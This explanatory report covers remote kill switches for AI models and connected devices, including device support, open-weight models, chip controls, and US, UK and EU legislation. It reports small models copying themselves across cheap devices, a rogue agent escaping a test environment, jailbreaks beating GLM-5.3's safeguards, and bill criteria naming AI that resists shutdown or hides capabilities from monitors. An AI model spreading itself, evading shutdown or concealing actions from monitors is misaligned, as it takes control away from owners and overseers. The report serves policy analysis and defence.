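Criminals already control insecure devices on a large scale through botnets, which are networks of infected devices that an attacker directs remotely. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. That figure doesn't show how many had lost support. Some cheap devices have weak security when sold, so an official end-of-support date would make little difference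 to them.

If the maker turns off its command server when support ends, it can no longer remotely disable a dangerous model. Cameras that need a lease to run will stop working when the lease expires, so if a maker that uses 72-hour leases goes bankrupt on Friday, its customers could be without cameras on Monday. The maker can prevent this by preparing a final update that removes the lease requirement, or by arranging for another company to renew the leases.

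Someone else may also register the maker's old domain name once it lapses, and cameras that still contact it will then connect to the new owner's server. If the cameras accept only signed updates and commands, the new owner can't install software on them or stop them, but may still learn where they are and that they are outdated. Registration costs a few dollars a year, so a responsible maker should keep the domain name for as long as many of its cameras are in use.

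Owners have fewer choices. They can replace the camera, disconnect it from the internet or install other software if the maker allows it. A camera that records to a memory card may work well for years offline, but one that needs the maker's server to show its pictures is useless once that server shuts down.

### Model servers open to the internet

A local model server is a program that runs a model on a person's own computer and answers requests from other programs. If it accepts requests only from the same computer, strangers can't reach it. Many people want to use it from a phone or second computer, so they let it accept requests over the network. If they also make it reachable from the internet and don't require a password, anyone who finds it can use it.

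If a stranger runs a model on someone else's server, the owner pays for the electricity and may notice only that the computer is slow. Depending on the software, the stranger might also read documents that the server can access, delete models or replace them. Replacing a model is the most serious of these for anyone who relies on the answers. A valid signature on the original model doesn't help if the server loads a different one without checking its signature.

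These servers are easy to forget. A small company may set one up for a trial, lose interest after a month and leave the computer running. The model's publisher doesn't know the server exists, and the developer of the server software can release a fix but can't install it unless the owner has turned on automatic updates. The internet provider is often the first company that could notice.

### Open-weight models

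A signature on an open-weight model lets users detect changes to the original, but it doesn't stop them from running a modified version. The program that checks the signature runs on the user's computer, so the user can turn the check off or choose another program. A user who changes the weights can also sign the result with a new key and configure the program to accept that key.

Publishers can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and a list of withdrawn models blocks them only on devices that check the list. Publishers also can't solve this by putting a disable function in the weights, because weights are numbers that a separate program uses to run the model. If the publisher's own program required a lease, meaning permission that expires unless renewed, users could load the same weights into a program that didn't.

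A license can forbid certain uses, and a court may enforce it against a company with a known address. Enforcement is slow, though, and does little against an anonymous user abroad.

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, shows why some people consider AI on devices outside central control dangerous. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the model can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's models with their safeguards on. Anthropic published the assessment and sells competing models, so it has an interest in the comparison. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation separately rated GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model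 for cyber tasks.

Better safeguards in the next release would help only with users who switch to it, because anyone who prefers GLM-5.3 can keep it. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities also help defenders find flaws in their own systems.

Someone other than the publisher may still control the system a model runs on. A company can block unapproved models on its employees' laptops, and a phone maker can refuse apps that contain a particular file. These controls work on managed devices but not on a private computer whose owner has full control over it.

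### Models that copy themselves

So far, a person has always decided to install the model. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which Anthropic published on October 12, 2026, examines whether a model could spread by itself. It reports that a model with 9 billion parameters got inference (using a trained model to produce answers) running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. In a simplified test of the complete process, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, spread copies through a small simulated network.

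Zhou and Freeman conclude that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate. A self-copying model would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off. This is partly true of ordinary malware, but a model might also work out how to run on devices its creator had never seen.

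The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists several important limits of the study that the researchers stated. The simulated devices didn't require a login, so the result is an upper bound on real-world success. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. The end-of-2026 date is a rough estimate.

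Cheap hardware is also slow. In one test, a 26-billion-parameter model running across 15 TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 100-token answer would take more than four minutes. Stanciuc reports that even a network as large as Kimwolf would have only about the computing power of 40 high-end Nvidia chips.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, rejected the study's main claim. He objected that the researchers' software started the programs, that the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread, and that the researchers left the target machines open. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a journalist at The Register raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. Ethan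 Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, regarded the study as a reminder to watch for dangerous thresholds.

Kurtzer is right that nobody showed a small model spreading across real household devices. He also points out that the programs were told to spread, but this matters less for security because a criminal could give the same instruction. A stronger objection is that the targets were unlocked, since breaking into unfamiliar devices could be the hardest step. But one botnet contained two million infected devices, which suggests that many real targets aren't well protected either.

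The expected speed of spread gives defenders some time. If the number of copies doubled every three days, it would take 21 doublings, or 63 days, to grow from one copy to about two million. Defenders could stop this growth by removing half of the copies every three days, and removing more would reduce the number. They wouldn't need to find every copy at once, though any that remained could start the growth again.

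### Benefits of local control

A device that nobody can reach from outside also has advantages, most clearly privacy. If a phone summarizes a medical letter with a local model, the letter doesn't have to leave the phone. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that rules in health care and finance often restrict sending sensitive data to outside servers, so a local model may be the only one a hospital can use.

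A local model also works without a network, which matters for a car in a tunnel or a translation app on a mountain path. It usually responds faster too, because it doesn't wait for a distant server. It keeps working if the provider has an outage, raises its prices, withdraws the model or closes. An expired certificate disabled Google Chromecasts in 2025, but a model that needs no certificate or server to run can't fail that way.

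Local control can even help stop a dangerous AI system. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs the largest public hub for models, responded to a rogue agent built with OpenAI technology. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that the company used GLM-5.2 to analyze data during the response. The case raised concern that American models' restrictions on cybersecurity work could drive customers to Chinese competitors. GLM-5.2 is also the model that spread through the simulated network in Anthropic's study. If its publisher could have disabled every copy, the publisher could have stopped misuse but could also have taken the model away from the defenders.

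To get these benefits, the owner has to install updates, make backups and notice when something goes wrong, all of which a cloud provider would otherwise do. A hospital with technical staff can manage this, but a family with six connected devices probably can't unless the manufacturers have set the devices up well.

### Measures that still help

Secure defaults help in all three situations because they don't depend on anyone reaching the device later. A camera should have its own password instead of one shared by every unit. A model server should accept requests only from the computer it runs on until the owner changes that setting, and should then require a login. Few owners change settings, so the default determines how most devices behave for years.

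Updates are the best protection for a device that still has a maker. The maker should state before the sale when support will end, so that buyers can compare a camera with three years of support to one with seven. Before support ends, the maker should fix known flaws, turn off functions that depend on its servers and tell owners which functions will stop working. For open-weight models, developers can at least keep the surrounding programs up to date. A patched model server protects against intruders even if the owner never replaces the model.

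Network filtering can protect a device that doesn't accept updates by reducing the number of people who can exploit its flaws, though the flaws remain. A home router can block incoming connections and put old cameras on a separate network, where they can't reach the family's computers. A factory operator can allow a camera to contact only one server.

Internet providers can see patterns that owners miss. A 9-billion-parameter model with 4 bits per weight is about 4.5 GB and would take an hour to upload from a home connection at 10 megabits per second. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic suggested providers could detect such large transfers between devices that don't normally communicate, and quarantine infected customers. Filters would miss transfers that look like ordinary downloads and sometimes flag a harmless backup. A provider should therefore warn the customer and limit the suspicious device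 first, because cutting off the whole household could also disconnect an alarm or a medical monitor.

Some infections will outlast all of these measures. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company's advice to make systems harder to infect and to prepare for self-copying models that never disappear. Factory and hospital owners can prepare by keeping signed copies of firmware and models offline. If an infection spreads, staff can then erase a device and restore it without using a network that may still be infected.

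## Who may disable a device, and how the power can be misused

A hospital that keeps signed copies of its models offline can recover from an infection without anybody's permission, but it can also keep using a model that the developer has withdrawn. Whether it should be able to do so is a question of authority that cryptography can't settle. A valid signature on a stop command proves that the holder of the command key sent it, but not that the holder had a good reason or the right to stop that device.

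### Five possible holders

For most devices, the owner has the best claim to the power to disable them. The owner paid for the device, bears the consequences when it stops, and usually knows what it is being used for at the time. A maker can't tell from a serial number whether a camera is monitoring a garden shed or a sick child. But the owner may be asleep, may not know that the model is flawed, or may be the person misusing it. In a shared household, an abusive partner who holds the account could lock out the person who uses the phone.

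An employer owns the laptops its staff use and is responsible for what an AI agent does on them, so there is a strong case for letting the employer stop the agent without asking each employee. The case is much weaker for an employee's own phone. If the employer can erase the whole phone to protect its work email, it can also erase family photos, and it might do so during a dispute over pay. Most of this objection no longer applies if the employer can disable or erase only work apps and work data.

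Manufacturers notice faults that no single owner could. A driver whose car brakes for no reason may blame the weather, while the manufacturer may receive fifty similar reports in a morning, and it has the engineers and the update service to respond. But its commercial interests often differ from its customers'. It could disable devices to push people toward a new model, punish repairs by independent workshops, or keep products out of countries where another company has the sales rights. An intruder who takes over its command system could also send commands to every device it has sold.

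The developer of a model that ten brands use may learn of a dangerous flaw before any of those brands does. This is a good reason to require the developer to warn them quickly, but a poor reason to let it stop the model directly. The same model might sort photos on one device and detect patients' falls on another, and the developer, unlike the device maker, usually doesn't know what state is safe for a device when the model stops.

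A government can act when the company is unwilling to, or is itself the problem. It can have intelligence that no company has, and courts and voters can hold it to account. But its power would extend across companies and could serve political ends, such as disabling protesters' phones or pressuring a foreign country. If one government gets the power to disable a product sold worldwide, others will ask for it too, and the maker will find it hard to justify refusing.

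The parties that can disable a device don't need equal powers. Anyone standing next to a dangerous machine should be able to stop it, which is why factories have emergency stop buttons. For remote commands, it makes more sense to give each party only the power it needs, and to let more people stop a device than restart it.

### Capability and use

Debates about kill switches often confuse evidence that a company could disable a device with evidence that it has done so.

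A test of buses in Norway is the clearest recent evidence that a manufacturer could remotely disable a product it has sold. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, examined two electric buses inside a mountain, where they were shielded from outside signals: a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter found that Yutong had direct digital access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, including access to the battery and power supply control system over a mobile connection. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus couldn't receive software over the air.

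Ruter didn't report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus. It planned stricter security requirements for future purchases, firewalls under local control, and a delay on incoming updates so that its staff could inspect them first. Any manufacturer, Chinese or not, that can remotely replace the software controlling a vehicle's battery can probably disable the vehicle. A bus without remote updates avoids this risk, but a mechanic has to visit it to fix a security flaw.

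Reports about solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into the kind the grid uses, describe both a possible means of remote access and an actual shutdown. In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made inverters and batteries. Its two unnamed sources didn't identify the manufacturers. Such a radio could bypass a firewall, but its presence doesn't prove that anyone planned to use it. The same article said that in November 2024 somebody in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, which left households without their solar power. Reuters couldn't establish how many inverters were disabled, but linked the episode to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. If that account is right, the motive was closer to a dispute over sales territory than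 to sabotage of the grid.

The robot vacuum case is smaller and documented in more detail, but only by the vacuum's owner. The engineer Harishankar Narayanan wrote in 2025 that he had blocked his iLife A11 from sending data to its maker while still allowing updates. A few days later it stopped working. Technicians got it running at the service center, but it failed again at home. Narayanan took it apart and found a log entry for a remote command from the time of the failure. When he reversed the change, the vacuum worked again. His account is good evidence that a remote command disabled the vacuum, but it doesn't establish whether an employee chose to punish him or an automatic system reacted to the missing data.

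The US government has also used its power over AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic made the models available again.

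| Case | Proven or reported capability | Proven or reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Yutong bus | Ruter's test found access to the power controls | None |
| Inverters with undocumented radios | Unnamed sources reported the radios | None |
| Inverters in November 2024 | Follows from the reported use | Reuters reported a shutdown from abroad |
| Robot vacuum | Follows from the reported use | Its owner found the command in a log |
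| Anthropic's models | Follows from the use | The company confirmed the suspension |

The suspension shows how an order can affect people it wasn't aimed at, although it wasn't a command to users' devices. The government wanted to exclude one group, but the company could only cut off everyone. The same could happen with phones. If a regulator ordered a phone maker to disable a feature for children and the maker couldn't tell which phones belonged to children, it would have to either disobey the order or disable the feature for adults too.

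Even a justified shutdown harms users who depend on the model. McEachran warns that a kill switch could disrupt work around the world and advises organizations to plan for a shutdown. A company with a second model from another supplier loses some quality for a few weeks, while one that has built its customer service on a single model may have to close that service. Companies therefore have reason to test their fallback, and whoever controls the switch has reason to give notice when the danger allows it.

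### The dispute over chips

An off switch in the chip would be harder to avoid than one in an app or operating system. The dispute over such switches mostly concerns powerful data center processors, but the arguments also apply to phones and robots. In May 2025, members of the US Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. In July, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, which the company designed for the Chinese market.

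NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in August that the company's chips had no kill switches or back doors and shouldn't have any. He argued that a disable function in hardware creates a single point of failure. Attackers who found a way to use it could harm hospitals and other services that rely on the chips. He also argued that buyers abroad would stop trusting American products. Reber cited the Clipper chip, a US government project of the 1990s that would have given officials a way to decrypt phone calls. Researchers found weaknesses in it, and the project failed. He rejected the comparison with remotely erasing a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls that function.

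Supporters of hardware controls answer that they aren't asking for a secret entrance. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that controls on data center chips require neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors, and that many of the necessary parts already exist. Chips already check signed firmware and attest to their software, and phones refuse unauthorized programs. On this view, the industry already relies on the kind of hardware that NVIDIA calls too dangerous.

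A location check also does much less than a kill switch. A server in a known place sends the chip a nonce and measures how long the signed answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

```
greatest distance = speed of light × round trip / 2
                  = 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2
                  = 1,500 km
```

A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from the server, provided that nobody has copied its key. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. The check can reveal a smuggled chip, but somebody still has to decide what to do about it.

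Licensing is closer to what Reber objects to. Researchers at RAND, another think tank, described in 2024 a chip that would need a signed license to keep working at full performance. The owner could load the license without connecting the chip to the internet, so the scheme doesn't require a channel for sudden stop commands. An intruder couldn't shut down a data center overnight, but could do so gradually by blocking license renewals. Someone who stole the licensing key could keep smuggled chips running.

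Reber's argument is convincing against a hidden or permanent command that any holder of one key could send. Leaked firmware keys have shown how badly such secrets can fail. His argument is much less convincing against a location check, which can't stop anything by itself. His strongest point is about the owner's control. A remote control works against an owner who smuggled the chip only if the owner can't switch it off, but that also leaves every honest buyer dependent on whoever holds the key. No design removes this conflict. Supporters therefore have to show that preventing smuggling is worth the dependence, and that a government wouldn't later use the licenses for something else.

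### Safeguards and their cost

Whoever holds the power can limit the damage from mistakes, stolen keys and bad intentions, usually by making the function slower or narrower.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people | One insider or one tired employee stopping a fleet | Minutes or hours if the second person can't be reached |
| Limited scope | A single key or command stopping every product | More commands to approve when the whole fleet is dangerous |
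| Staged release | A faulty command reaching all devices at once | The last devices keep running the flawed model longer |
| Public log | Secret use of the function | Little time, but it can show criminals which devices are off |
| Appeal | A wrong order lasting indefinitely | Nothing if the order stays in force meanwhile, otherwise continued danger |
| Owner's override | A remote mistake causing harm on the spot | Some owners will override a justified stop |

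Suppose each approver would wrongly accept one in 20 false requests. If their mistakes are independent, both accept only one in 400. People who work in the same office and trust the same dashboard don't make independent mistakes, so the second approver should check the evidence separately. The delay depends on how the company chooses its approvers. If each person answers the phone within ten minutes 90% of the time, two named people both answer 81% of the time. A rule that accepts any two of five people does far better:

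```
two named people:     0.9 × 0.9                   = 81%
any two of five:      1 - 0.1^5 - 5 × 0.9 × 0.1^4 = 99.95%
```

The larger group also gives an attacker more people to bribe or deceive, but the attacker still needs two of them.

Limiting each command key to one group of devices can slow an emergency shutdown more than a company expects. If a company divides a million cameras into 100 equal groups, a thief with one group's key can stop only 10,000 cameras. But if all the cameras turn out to be dangerous and each group's command takes two minutes to approve, one team needs 200 minutes to approve them all. The company could keep a master key in a safe for such emergencies and require four people to use it. This brings back some of the risk that a thief could stop every camera, though the thief would have to break into the safe instead of a server.

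In a staged release, the company might stop 1% of its million cameras, wait half an hour, stop another 9%, wait another half hour and then stop the rest. If the first command makes cameras restart endlessly, it affects 10,000 customers instead of a million. But 900,000 cameras keep running the flawed model for an hour. That delay is acceptable if the model mislabels cats, but not if it fails to detect people near a saw. Where lives are at risk, the company should start with the most dangerous devices and shorten the waits, which it can do safely only if it has practiced on a harmless dummy model.

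A public log needn't name customers. The operator can publish a hash of each command immediately and the details a month later. The hash lets outsiders check that the operator didn't change the record, and the delay keeps burglars from using the log to find disabled alarms. The log deters abuse only if somebody reads it, such as a regulator, a consumer group or one of the operator's competitors.

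If a disabling order stays in force during an appeal, a shop whose payment terminals the maker disabled by mistake may lose a week's income. But suspending every order under appeal would let anyone with a dangerous robot keep it running for longer just by filing one. A reasonable rule is to keep safety orders in force during appeals, suspend orders over unpaid bills or breached contracts, and compensate owners for mistakes. Each order could also expire on a set date unless the operator justifies it again.

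An owner's override should require someone to be at the device, perhaps holding down a button and entering a passcode. This keeps out remote attackers and most thieves. The override should also limit the harm from a mistaken shutdown without restarting the model, in case the shutdown was justified. On a medical pump, it could start a fixed program that a doctor has approved, and on a delivery robot it could release the brakes so that people can push the robot off the road.

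### The bills in the US Congress

Members of the House of Representatives introduced three bills on the subject in 2026. None had become law by early December, and all three will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January.

The most detailed is H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. The bill applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

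These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the rules through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary would have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version.

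The same Secretary could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill requires consultation, not agreement, so this isn't approval by three people. The announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), speaks of systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred. Any of these events would count:

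- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It behaves in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

The last of these could be very broad, since a chatbot that misunderstands a request might arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. The requirement that an order be proportionate offers some protection. However, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach of Hugging Face began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed that breach two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. The bill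 might therefore not have applied to the event that prompted it, though lawyers could dispute whether an agent that has left the test environment is still being tested.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. A company could therefore wait up to a week after receiving the order for an answer. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

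The fine for defying an emergency order could be up to $20 million a day, and for other violations up to $2 million. A company at the bill's revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine would be ruinous. A company that earns $10 billion a year from its system takes in about $27 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply. For such a company, the Attorney General's power to go to court would matter more than the fine.

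The bill doesn't require anyone to test the shutdown function in advance. CISA would publish voluntary standards within 180 days, and the Secretary would have to verify compliance after an order by audit, telemetry, inspection or other forensic review. A faulty shutdown function might therefore be discovered only when it is needed. The bill also doesn't create a public log. The Secretary would report each order to Congress, but the companies' nonpublic information would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

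The bill mostly doesn't cover copies on users' devices. Apps call a phone's built-in model through an interface, so a lawyer could argue that the maker offers it to others. But the model would also have to meet both financial thresholds, and a small on-device model probably wouldn't cost $100 million to train. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said in August that the bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models, since people can change them however they like after downloading them. He left open whether they might later become part of an alert system. CISA would have to update the definitions every year and consider how companies release their weights, so the bill's coverage could change.

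Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 9. It would direct NIST to write standards for finding AI agents on an organization's systems, verifying who built and operates them, and monitoring what they do. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would also explain how to revoke an agent's access at any time. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that NIST would have a year to write the standards and that most organizations could choose whether to follow them.

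| | AI Kill Switch Act | Stop Rogue AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Companies with very large commercial AI systems | Federal agencies and contractors; other organizations voluntarily |
| Who can stop the AI | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security by order | The organization where the agent runs |
| Testing | No test of the shutdown function; a check after each order | Guidance on evaluating agents' security and reliability |
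| Copies on users' devices | Mostly not | Agents on the organization's own systems |
| Open weights | Not as written | An organization could stop an agent whatever model it uses, but only on its own systems |

For edge devices, the second bill may be more useful despite its weaker obligations. An order to a cloud provider wouldn't affect an agent that runs on a downloaded model, but an employer that keeps an inventory of agents can stop such an agent on a company laptop. Axios also reports that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions, which would help establish what an agent had done.

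Republican Tom Kean Jr. introduced the third bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, on September 24. It would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to his announcement, distributed by Targeted News Service.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI made a fair point for federal action when he told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down. The government got two models suspended in June, but it used export controls, which are meant for trade. An explicit law could at least specify the grounds for a shutdown order, the deadlines and the appeal process. But it would also make such orders easier to give, and a future government might read "unintended goal" more broadly than the bill's sponsors do.

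### The British refusal

Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. The remark in the title expresses a common objection, that a country which stops its own AI would still face the systems built in the United States. A British order could cut off British users of an American service but couldn't stop the model for everyone else.

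That is a good argument against relying on a national switch, but a weaker argument against having one. Britain may still need to stop a faulty model in its own hospitals or trains. Going without a switch also doesn't protect British users from other countries' switches. The US export controls in June were aimed at foreign nationals, which would include most people in Britain.

### European Union law

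Two EU laws are relevant, but neither creates a general remote kill switch. Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". This gives the power to whoever uses the system, such as a hospital or an employer, and a local button may be enough. Most phone features, including message summaries, aren't high-risk and don't need a stop button.

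Article 20 separately requires manufacturers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system, as appropriate, if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. A company that cannot reach its products remotely could still comply by recalling them, but that would take longer. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the model is open-weight, this could end official downloads but could not erase the copies people already have.

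The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026, postpones them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and to August 2, 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as elevators. A buyer of a high-risk system today has to ask for a stop function in the contract instead of relying on Article 14.

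The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products more broadly, from cameras to operating systems. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main requirements take effect on December 11, 2027. Products will have to protect themselves against unauthorized access and, where applicable, install security updates automatically by default and let users opt out easily. Manufacturers will generally have to provide security fixes for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be used for less time.

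The act doesn't require a disable function, but a manufacturer that builds one will have to secure it like any other part of the product. The act also gives owners the right to opt out of automatic updates, which preserves some of their control but leaves some devices with known flaws. It doesn't cover vehicles, which have their own cybersecurity rules, so it wouldn't settle the question that Ruter's test raised. A bus operator that wants to inspect updates before they reach its vehicles has to negotiate that right when it buys them.
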